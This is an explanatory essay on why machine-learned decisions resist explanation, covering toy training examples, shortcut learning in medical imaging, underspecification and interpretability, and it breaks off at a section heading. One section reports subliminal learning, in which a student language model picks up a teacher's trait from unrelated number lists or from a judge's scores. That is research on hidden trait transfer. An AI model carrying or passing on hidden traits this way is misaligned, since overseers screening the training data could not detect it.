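# Machine-learned decisions that their designers cannot explain, and the commercial pressure to deploy them early

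## How a learned decision differs from a programmed one

In ordinary programming, a person writes the steps that turn an input into an output. In machine learning, a person collects examples of past inputs and their outputs, and an automatic procedure called training searches for a function, called a model, that reproduces those outputs from the inputs. Banks use models to score loan applicants, employers use them to sort job candidates, and chatbots run on very large ones. The people who build the larger models often cannot explain why a given input produced a given output, but companies sell and use them anyway.

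A loan officer might write a rule to refuse anyone who missed more than one payment in the past year or whose monthly debts exceed 40% of monthly income. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her can get a complete answer, which is the rule itself. She can also ask why the limit is 40%, and the officer has to give a reason, perhaps that people above it couldn't cover an unexpected car repair. The reason may be a bad one, but someone had it before the rule existed, and other people can argue with it.

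### Training, one step at a time

Now let the bank throw the rule away and keep only its records. Take three old loans (a real lender would use many thousands) and two facts about each borrower: how many payments they had missed in the year before the loan, and how often they had moved house. Write 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. The model is a simple score:

score = *a* × missed payments + *b* × house moves

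Here *a* and *b* are the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They have to start somewhere, so let both be 0.1. The first borrower had missed two payments and moved once, which gives a score of 0.3. She defaulted, so the right answer was 1 and the error is 0.7. The procedure then shifts each parameter in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and shifts it further where the input was larger:

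new parameter = old parameter + 0.1 × error × input

The 0.1 sets the size of the step, so *a* rises by 0.1 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.14, to 0.24, and *b* rises by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, to 0.17. The same borrower would now score 0.65, which is closer to the truth. Mathematicians call this gradient descent. Error times input is, up to a constant factor, the downhill slope of the squared error, so each step reduces the squared error a little. The errors for the other two borrowers change *a* and *b* in the same way.

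| Borrower | Missed payments | House moves | Outcome | Score | Error | *a* afterwards | *b* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.240 | 0.170 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.240 | 0.153 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.285 | 0.244 |

The procedure then returns to the first borrower and repeats. After many passes, with steps that gradually shrink, *a* settles near 0.43 and *b* near 0.21, the pair that gives the smallest total of squared errors on these three loans. The bank picks a cut-off, say 0.5, and lends to applicants who score below it. An applicant with one missed payment and no house move scores 0.43 and gets the loan, but one house move would raise the score to 0.64 and the bank would refuse.

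Nobody at the bank decided that a house move should lower an applicant's score by 0.21, though people did choose which facts to record, what shape the formula should have, what counts as an error, and where to put the cut-off. Learning from data does not by itself make a decision inexplicable. This formula has only two parameters, so the bank can see that the move tipped the second case, because the applicant would have passed without it.

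Size and structure do that. The models behind chatbots and image recognisers are neural networks, which *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) describes as stacks of layers, with one for input, one for output and one or many "hidden" layers between them. Each layer computes a large number of weighted sums like the one above, changes the results in a nonlinear way (by turning negative numbers into zero, for instance) and passes them to the next. The training loop stays the same, but finding how much each parameter contributed to the error now means working backwards through the layers, which takes calculus and a great deal of computing. The loop also doesn't need a loan officer's labels. For a language model, the right answer is the next word of an existing text, and a program that plays Go can train on whether it won, without anyone marking its individual moves.

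In the small model, the meaning of *b* was clear because it multiplied house moves, but a parameter deep inside a network multiplies combinations of combinations of the original inputs, and it may play some part in almost every decision the model makes. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts the largest current models at hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, and argues that even full access to them may not reveal what led to a particular output. A bank with such a model could print every number for the applicant, and neither of them would understand the decision any better.

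### Correlation and cause

The value *b* = 0.21 comes from three old loans, in which borrowers who had moved more often also defaulted more than their missed payments alone would suggest. Losing a job may cause people both to move somewhere cheaper and to fall behind on their debts, in which case the move itself does not cause the default. Or moving may be expensive enough to push people into default. Training cannot distinguish these explanations because it only compares scores with outcomes, and both would produce the same records.

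For some purposes this is harmless. A bank that only wants to predict who will default next month doesn't need to know why people default, provided that next month resembles the months in its files. Problems arise when conditions change or somebody acts on the score. If rents jump and solvent people start moving house, the model will still count 0.21 against them for each move. If an applicant puts off a move in order to qualify, her score improves, but under the first explanation her risk stays the same. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* gives a contrasting example, in which a credit model relies on years of payment history and a person who improves that history does become a better risk. The formula includes both inputs, but its parameters don't show which one affects the risk itself.

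### Three ways of not knowing why

Opacity here means that a person cannot find out why a system gave a particular output, so the same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. In 2016 the scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists as secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and how machine-learning algorithms work at scale.

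When a bank turns down an applicant, the decision may be opaque to her for three reasons. The first is secrecy, where the bank knows the reason but withholds it. Müller calls this "shallow" opacity, since the bank could produce a justification if it wished. The second is technical illiteracy, where the bank gives her the formula or the code but she cannot understand it, because, as *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) notes, reading code is a specialist skill. Someone with the right training could explain it to her. The third is the size of the model, and only this one affects the designers too. If the model is large enough, she can have all the files and question the engineers who built it, and still get no answer.

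*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) explains that people can fail to understand a learning system they made because the system has set part of its own program. Some of the result comes from instructions that people gave, some follows logically from those instructions, and some comes from statistics in the training data. The builders may not know which parts are which. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), even an expert may not know what pattern the system found, let alone how it found it.

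Burrell separated the three kinds of opacity because they call for different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose information, and an expert can explain a system to a layman, but neither helps much with a model that nobody understands. It is also easy to pass one kind off as another. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that people often overstate technical opacity, because a company can disclose a great deal about even the most inscrutable model. Cofone illustrates this with nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after an illness. The company fought for years to limit what it had to reveal. In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to disclose policies, training materials, staff records and the workings of an internal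 review board, none of which requires anyone to decipher a model.

Developers can report what data went in, how they tested the model and how often it errs, and claiming that the model is complex does not excuse withholding any of that. But an error rate does not explain why the system cut short a particular patient's care, and if the model is too complex to read, even a candid company cannot explain it. The company did choose that model, though, and a lender that settles for a model with two parameters avoids the problem. *Brokerage in the Black Box* treats the problem as a lasting property of large models. That is a strong claim about a young technology, and researchers who try to read trained networks work on the opposite assumption.

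### From theory to prediction

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Both picture nature as a box that takes in variables and produces a response. The first culture assumes a form for the inside of the box, typically a simple equation plus random noise, then fits it to the data and draws conclusions about nature from the result. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in this group. The remaining 2% treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts the response well. They judge it by its accuracy on a test set of cases kept out of the training.

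Breiman belonged to the 2%. He had spent thirteen years as a consultant, and for the US Environmental Protection Agency he built a model that could tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine, with 95% accuracy. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, finds his sympathies unsurprising given that career. Breiman complained that the majority mistook their equations for the world. When a statistician fits an assumed equation, he wrote, the conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism." He recalled a study of faculty salaries in which the coefficient for gender passed the usual test of significance, and colleagues accepted it as strong evidence of discrimination. He thought they had focused on the model and neglected the problem, including whether the data could answer it at all. In his own simulation, the standard checks failed to reject a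 straight-line model until the data were extremely nonlinear.

In a fair number of cases, nobody had checked whether the understanding lost in the move to machine learning was correct.

Breiman acknowledged that more accurate methods could be harder to interpret. His favourite method, the random forest, takes a vote among many decision trees, each a branching series of simple questions. On a data set of letters of the alphabet, the forest misclassified 3.4% of the test cases, compared with 12.4% for a single tree. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the method worked.

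Leo Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random numbers from which the parameters started. He got 32 different solutions with about equal error on the test set, and each gave a different picture of how the inputs produced the output. Even an engineer who could fully explain one of these networks would not know whether the world works the same way.

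*Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (Cristianini, 2019) describes how artificial intelligence researchers moved from programming rules to learning from data. The field's pioneers had hoped to discover the principles of language or vision and then program them, much as space engineers start from the laws of physics, but after decades of work they had no usable translation system. From the late 1990s, researchers in one area after another settled for statistical patterns in large collections of data. (Breiman dates the new community to the mid-1980s; Cristianini presumably means the point at which its methods took over.) Frederick Jelinek, who built statistical language models at IBM, had already joked, "Whenever I fire a linguist, our systems performance goes up" (quoted in Cristianini, 2023, *To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it*).

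Cristianini describes three shortcuts that developers took. The first was to give up on explicit models, which meant they no longer had to understand the task but needed huge amounts of data. The second was to gather data already on the web instead of commissioning their own. They still had to tell the system what counted as success, so the third was to use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the one that matters, such as clicks for user satisfaction. Machine-learning researchers also use "shortcut" more narrowly, for a model's reliance on a coincidental pattern in place of the thing its designers had in mind. Cristianini argues that bias and unexplainable decisions come from the same choices that made the field succeed, so he doubts that anyone can fix these problems one at a time. He also concedes that without the first shortcut, researchers would still be looking for rules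 to tell a cat from a dog.

Software engineers have long spoken of technical debt, the extra work that a hasty job leaves for later. In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain says that we run up a similar debt in knowledge when we accept a machine's answers "without independently trying to ascertain the theories that might animate them." Doctors do something similar when they prescribe a drug that works for reasons nobody knows.

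The small bank is in debt by this definition, even though its model is completely transparent, because no one there knows why house moves help to predict default. But the bank knows which pattern it can't explain, and could start looking for an explanation by asking its borrowers why they moved. A bank whose model has a billion parameters does not know which patterns need explaining.

This raises the questions of what goes unnoticed in a learned system while its answers are still correct, and why companies deploy it before anyone has examined how it reaches them.

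## How training picks correlations nobody chose, and why tests miss them

What a model picks up from its data depends on what training rewards, and that fits into one formula. Write *x* for the facts about a case, *y* for what happened, and *f* for the model, so that *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction. A loss function ℓ turns each prediction and outcome into a penalty, such as the squared error in the loan example. Training searches for the *f* with the smallest average penalty over the *n* examples:

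*L*(*f*) = (1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + ℓ(*f*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Developers sometimes add a term that favours small parameters, but no term measures whether a pattern makes sense to a doctor or will hold in another town. In the loan score, training keeps adjusting *b* as long as house moves help to predict the remaining errors, no matter why they do.

### A rule that passes its test

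A hypothetical hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of whom also have asthma. The doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they send those 100 straight to intensive care, and only 5 of them die. The other 900 get ordinary care, and 90 of them die. A model that ignores asthma and has no other information does best by predicting the overall death rate, 9.5%, for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.08598. Predicting 5% for asthmatics and 10% for everyone else lowers the error to 0.08575. The gain is tiny, but training favors predictions with lower error, so the trained model will treat asthma as a sign of safety.

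The hospital tests the model on its next 1,000 patients. The doctors still send asthmatics to intensive care, so the death rates stay the same and the predictions are right for both groups. Then, to save beds, the hospital starts using the model to send home every patient with a predicted risk below 7%. That includes all 100 asthmatics, and 20 of them die at home.

| | Deaths among 100 asthmatics | Deaths among 900 others | Loss if the model uses asthma | Loss if the model ignores asthma |
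|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test | 5 | 90 | 0.08575 | 0.08598 |
| After asthmatics go home | 20 | 90 | 0.09925 | 0.09813 |

For the patients in the bottom row, the model that ignores asthma has the lower loss. No test on the hospital's old records could have revealed that, because the test and the later use are averages over different things:

test risk = average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over cases drawn from *P*

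deployment risk = average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over cases drawn from *Q*

Here *P* is the mix of patients, treatments and outcomes that produced the records, and *Q* is the mix that the model meets in use. A bigger test set gives a more precise estimate of the test risk, but that estimate applies to the deployment risk only if *P* and *Q* are alike. In this hospital, the link between asthma and death changed because the hospital acted on the predictions, even though the patients stayed the same.

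Something close to this nearly happened in the mid-1990s. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project that set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a weighted score much like the bank's. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.)

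The team also tried a program that learned rules in plain words, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Caruana later recalled, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the team took the rule to the doctors. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real because asthmatics tended to go straight to intensive care, as in the invented hospital.

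Nobody could read the neural networks, but the team assumed that they contained the same pattern. The team knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatics or deleting the asthma column, though deleting the column might not have been enough because the records also noted wheezing. It still kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial because it had no way of knowing what else they had learned. For example, if doctors had also treated pregnant women more aggressively, a network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct that by changing a single weight.

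So no patient came to harm, and nobody confirmed that the networks had learned the rule. The case does show that a pattern can be true in the records, improve the test score and still be dangerous to act on. In the 2022 slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says that a model with the asthma pattern is a good one for health insurers and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know who will die given the care patients usually get, so for an insurer *Q* is close to *P*.

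Medical records contain many patterns of this kind because they reflect what doctors did as well as how ill the patients were. In one of the pneumonia data sets, patients who had no blood urea nitrogen test had a lower risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors typically don't order that test for people who look healthy. A model that uses the missing value relies indirectly on the doctor's judgement, and would lose that information if the hospital began to test everyone.

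### Networks that recognised the hospital

Images can contain far more shortcuts (spurious correlations that a model relies on) than a table of 46 medical facts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models to detect pneumonia, then tested each one on new images from the hospitals it had trained on and on images from other hospitals.

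A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the new Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the new NIH images alone, so it did much better on the mixture than on either part.

It could do so because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as showing pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. If you draw one image with pneumonia and one without at random from the mixed test set, nearly three times out of four the first will be from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone would score 0.861.

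A separate network trained to identify the hospital got 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images right and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right. But the network didn't need the token, since most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

That evidence shows only that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital. To test whether it did, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each institution varied.

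| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from the same two | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital did not help predict the disease, the internal and external scores were nearly equal. As the hospital became more predictive, the networks scored higher on the internal test and tended to score lower in Indiana. A developer who compared these five networks by their internal test scores would have chosen the one that did worst in Indiana.

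The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai also labeled its images more loosely, counting one as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. In the original comparison, the network trained on both institutions had the highest score in Indiana (networks trained on only one reached 0.725 and 0.756), so pooling the data may well have helped, though much less than you would expect from the 0.931.

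Training and testing within one hospital wouldn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one of the scanners stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers discovered this only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

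Two years later, during the pandemic, developers rushed to build networks that could supposedly detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many developers took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected people from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They used 408 images of infected patients, gathered from publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH images of uninfected people. They also built a second collection entirely from the region of Valencia in Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts.

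The networks did almost perfectly on new images from their own collection and much worse on images from the other. DeGrave and colleagues report that AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other, so training on the more careful collection did not prevent the drop. Simpler models showed the same gap, and it persisted when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

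To find out what the networks were using, the researchers altered the images. They swapped the markers that show left and right between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The uninfected patient's predicted odds of infection rose from about one in a million to about even, although the lungs were unchanged. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. In another patient's X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources had sat or stood differently.

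The networks did respond partly to the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues estimate that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the performance. That estimate is partly a judgement, since the researchers could not separate every influence. Better data can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that screen a collection of images for particular shortcuts before anyone trains on it. These networks detected telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Such a screen can rule out only the shortcuts it was built to detect.

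### A signal that nobody could find

Researchers can point to a metal token once they have found it, but other cues are harder to identify. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally consider close to impossible. The networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. They reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

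The researchers then tested the explanations they could think of for how the network predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. Diagnoses reached at most 0.61, as did breast density and age in the mammograms. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65. Because Black patients tend to have denser bones, the researchers also removed the bone information from the images, but the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95.

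The signal was spread across the image, and in most cases a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. The networks still performed well when the researchers blurred the images, added noise, or filtered out everything except fine texture, which left no anatomy that a person could recognise. They also performed well when all the images came from a single hospital or a single type of machine, so a local quirk like Mount Sinai's inverted colours is an unlikely explanation.

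Gichoya and colleagues concede that a combination of features they couldn't find might account for part of the result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, reached a different conclusion. Its networks predicted age and sex well across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The race predictions seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. This does not refute the X-ray result, since heart ultrasounds may contain less of whatever the X-ray networks were using, but it does mean that race is harder to predict from some kinds of medical image than from others.

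These networks predicted race because the researchers had trained them to. A network trained to detect disease is not trained to predict race, but if one racial group's illnesses went undiagnosed more often in the training records, race would help to predict the recorded diagnosis and training would reward its use. A developer could not remove the cue that reveals race, because nobody knows what it is, and a radiologist checking the network's work could not spot it.

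### Equal scores, different models

So far it has looked as if the data force a particular shortcut on the model. Often they leave the matter open. Suppose the hospital's records have one column for asthma and another for an inhaler, and every asthmatic in them has an inhaler, while nobody else does. The model predicts

risk = 0.10 + *u* × asthma + *v* × inhaler

where each column contains a 1 or a 0. To predict 5% for asthmatics, *u* + *v* has to equal −0.05. Any pair of numbers with that sum gives the same predictions for every patient in the records, and therefore the same loss in training and in the test.

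The starting values of *u* and *v*, which developers usually choose at random, determine which pair training arrives at. Because the two columns are identical, every step changes *u* and *v* by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. If *u* starts at 0.02 and *v* at −0.01, they end at −0.01 and −0.04. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. At a hospital that does not record inhalers, the first model predicts a risk of 9% for an asthmatic patient and the second predicts 6%. With a cut-off of 7%, the patient gets a bed under the first model but goes home under the second, because the models started from different random values.

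*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its name. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use. Breiman's 100 small networks, which reached 32 different solutions, are an early example. Underspecification differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and then fails on new cases from the same source. An ordinary test detects overfitting, but it does not reveal the differences between the models an underspecified procedure can return, because they all pass.

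When the COVID-19 researchers tried to reconstruct published systems, they found that one set of instructions can lead to "a whole range of models" because of randomness in training, as they explain in Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. Auditing one reconstruction might therefore have revealed little about the others, and the researchers ended up auditing hundreds of models.

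A buyer therefore can't assume that a good result for one version of a product applies to the next. If the company retrains the model on the same data with the same method, the new version may have the same test score but treat some patients differently. To find out which version is better, the company would have to test them on something else.

### Traits in lists of numbers

A patient person could have found the tokens and the inverted colours by looking through the medical images. Language models can learn correlations that careful reading of the training data does not reveal. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a student can pick up a trait from its teacher even if the text has nothing to do with that trait, and they called the effect subliminal learning.

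*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. In the standard version, according to *Mechanist* (2026), they discard every example with a formatting fault or a possible connection to the trait, and train a student model on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same base model, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal after training, it sometimes answers, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

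A simplified example with two parameters shows one way that lists of numbers can pass a trait, such as mentioning cats often, from a teacher model to a student model. Let *p* alone determine how often a model mentions cats, and let the sum *p* + *q* determine how it continues a list of numbers. Both parameters start at 0 in both models. Raising the teacher's *p* to 0.2 gives it the trait and also raises the sum that determines its lists to 0.2. The student trains only on those lists. Because *p* and *q* affect the lists equally, each training step raises both by the same amount, until their sum is 0.2 and *p* is 0.1. The student has then acquired half the trait from data that never mentions cats. Any pair with a sum of 0.2 would have matched the lists equally well, so this is another case of underspecification, in which the shared starting point determines which pair training reaches. In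 a student from a different model family, *p* might have no effect on the lists, and the trait would not pass.

Real models have billions of parameters, but the experiments fit this picture fairly well. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, although recent work has also found transfer between different models when the teacher's texts cover a broad range of subjects. The effect can depend on very few tokens, the words or pieces of words in which a language model writes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a study of the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student mostly removed the effect.

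A student model may not end up with exactly its teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers 30 different favourite colours and measured how training on their number sequences changed students' probability of naming each colour. Transfer was strong within clusters of similar colours, so a developer who tested a student only for its teacher's favourite could miss a shift towards similar colours.

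In reinforcement learning, a student model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass from the judge to the student through the scores alone, and claims to be the first demonstration of this with a language model as the judge. But the researchers detected no transfer when they built a judge with the same preference from other data or on another model.

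It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Most experiments use harmless preferences, such as a liking for owls, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that their results do not show whether the student model now prefers owls or whether owls have just become a more readily available answer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, an inexpensive method of further training that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, other methods may be largely safe. But OpenAI does not disclose how its training service for customers works, so it is hard for outsiders to settle the question for the GPT models. Meanwhile, companies that screen training text by reading it may be overestimating that safeguard.

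### What testing elsewhere can and cannot catch

When a test is too close to the training data, the obvious response is external validation, which uses data from a place or time that played no part in development. It estimates the average loss over a third mix of cases, in the hope that this mix resembles *Q* more closely than *P* does. In the X-ray studies, external validation exposed the pneumonia network's dependence on the hospital and showed that the COVID-19 networks' near-perfect scores fell to mediocre ones on outside data. Researchers could find these problems without first knowing about the tokens or the scanners.

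A score can also fall for reasons other than shortcuts. The new hospital may see milder cases or label them differently, and Zech and colleagues point out that such differences may even make an external score higher than the internal one. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tried other labels and simpler models before they attributed the fall to shortcuts.

A network can score well on X-rays from new hospitals and still rely on a shortcut, because some shortcuts work at many hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that detects tubes would do well at any hospital where the X-rays come from patients already under treatment. In an emergency department, where patients don't have tubes yet, it could miss those who need one. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex in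 X-rays from new hospitals. If men were overrepresented among infected patients at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a network could use sex as a shortcut and pass the external test.

The asthma rule, which treats asthma as a sign of safety, would probably also pass external validation at other hospitals. They presumably send asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care too, so their records would contain the same pattern. Only a hospital that had already started sending asthmatics home would have the data to expose the error.

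In a stress test, the tester deliberately changes one thing in the input and watches the output, rather than looking for new data. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped the markers. A stress test can catch even a shortcut that works everywhere. For example, someone could give the pneumonia model the same patient's record with and without asthma, and would see that asthma lowers the predicted risk when it should raise it. This takes a minute and requires no understanding of how the model works internally, but someone has to think of asthma first. Gichoya and colleagues tried many changes to X-rays, and none removed the race signal. Even when they covered the regions that seemed to matter most, the AUC stayed at 0.67 or above.

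A trial in real use would measure the deployment risk directly. Zech and colleagues recommend testing such systems prospectively, at several sites and in the setting where doctors would use them. However, such a trial would expose patients to that risk. The pneumonia researchers could have learned what happens to asthmatics without intensive care by withholding it from some of them at random, but Caruana and colleagues observe that experiments of this kind are usually unethical. The 1990s team faced the same difficulty, and left the neural networks out of its planned trial because it could not identify the other patterns that might put patients at risk.

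There probably were other patterns like the asthma one. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients of whom 10.86% had died, and trained a model whose every term a doctor could look at on a graph. The model still gave patients with asthma a lower risk. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

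## How much of a trained network can now be read

The team that kept its neural networks out of the pneumonia trial had all of the networks' parameters, and anyone who downloads an open model today has all of that model's parameters. But the parameters alone do not show which patterns the output depends on.

Trained networks are hard to read partly because a single parameter has no meaning of its own. Each weighted sum in a layer belongs to one unit, called a neuron, and the number the neuron outputs is its activation. If you swap two neurons in a layer, along with all the parameters that lead into and out of them, the list of parameters changes but the network gives the same output for every input. Three neurons can be ordered in six ways. For a thousand neurons, the number of orderings has 2,568 digits, and every ordering describes the same function.

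In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by 27 researchers, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Researchers in their field, mechanistic interpretability, try to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts.

### Neurons, features and circuits

The obvious way to start is with one neuron at a time. A researcher shows the network many inputs and notes which ones make the neuron's activation large. If it is large for the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, the neuron may stand for blue. But a neuron could track blue without affecting the output, so the researcher also sets the activation by hand, runs the rest of the network and checks whether the output moves towards or away from blue things.

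Some neurons pass both tests, but many respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The standard example, described in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image recogniser that Google built in 2014. It responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Researchers therefore began to study combinations of neurons. A layer of *d* neurons produces *d* activations, which you can treat as the coordinates of a point in *d*-dimensional space. A feature usually means a direction in that space. Barez and colleagues require that how far the activations lie along the direction predicts whether some concept is present, and that changing this amount changes how the network handles the concept. A neuron that stands for blue is the special case in which the direction runs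 along one axis.

A circuit is a set of such parts and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. One well-known circuit helps language models continue a repeated phrase. It uses two attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. The first head marks each word with the word that came before it. When the current word has appeared earlier, the second head uses those marks to find the word that followed it last time, and the model predicts that word.

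Researchers can find one mechanism behind a model's behavior and still miss others. For example, they have identified a direction in a language model's activations that makes the model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

### More features than neurons

A single neuron can respond to both cats and cars. The most influential explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. A team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied this in small artificial networks in 2022.

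The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three features, A, B and C. Two neurons give a flat plane, and the three directions fit into it most evenly at 120 degrees to one another:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network switches a feature on by setting the two activations to that feature's coordinates. A later layer reads a feature back by multiplying each activation by the feature's matching coordinate and adding the results. If A is on, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for A is then 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The reading for C is also −0.5.

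| Features on | Activations | A reads | B reads | C reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only A on, a nonlinear step that turns negative numbers into zero removes the errors, leaving 1, 0 and 0. With two features on, each reads at half its strength, and with all three on, they cancel out and the information is lost. The first neuron takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so anyone who studied it alone would find that it responds to all three.

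The arrangement is useful only if features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is independently active for 5% of inputs, then about 5% of the inputs that activate any feature will activate at least two. If each is active for 50% of inputs, more than half will. Extra dimensions also help. Two features in the plane overlap by 0.5, but two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.01, so a large layer could hold many features with little interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the conditions as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

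The toy case proves that superposition is possible, and superposition would explain polysemantic neurons in large models. But Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis, partly because neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give every feature its own. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

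### Separating the features

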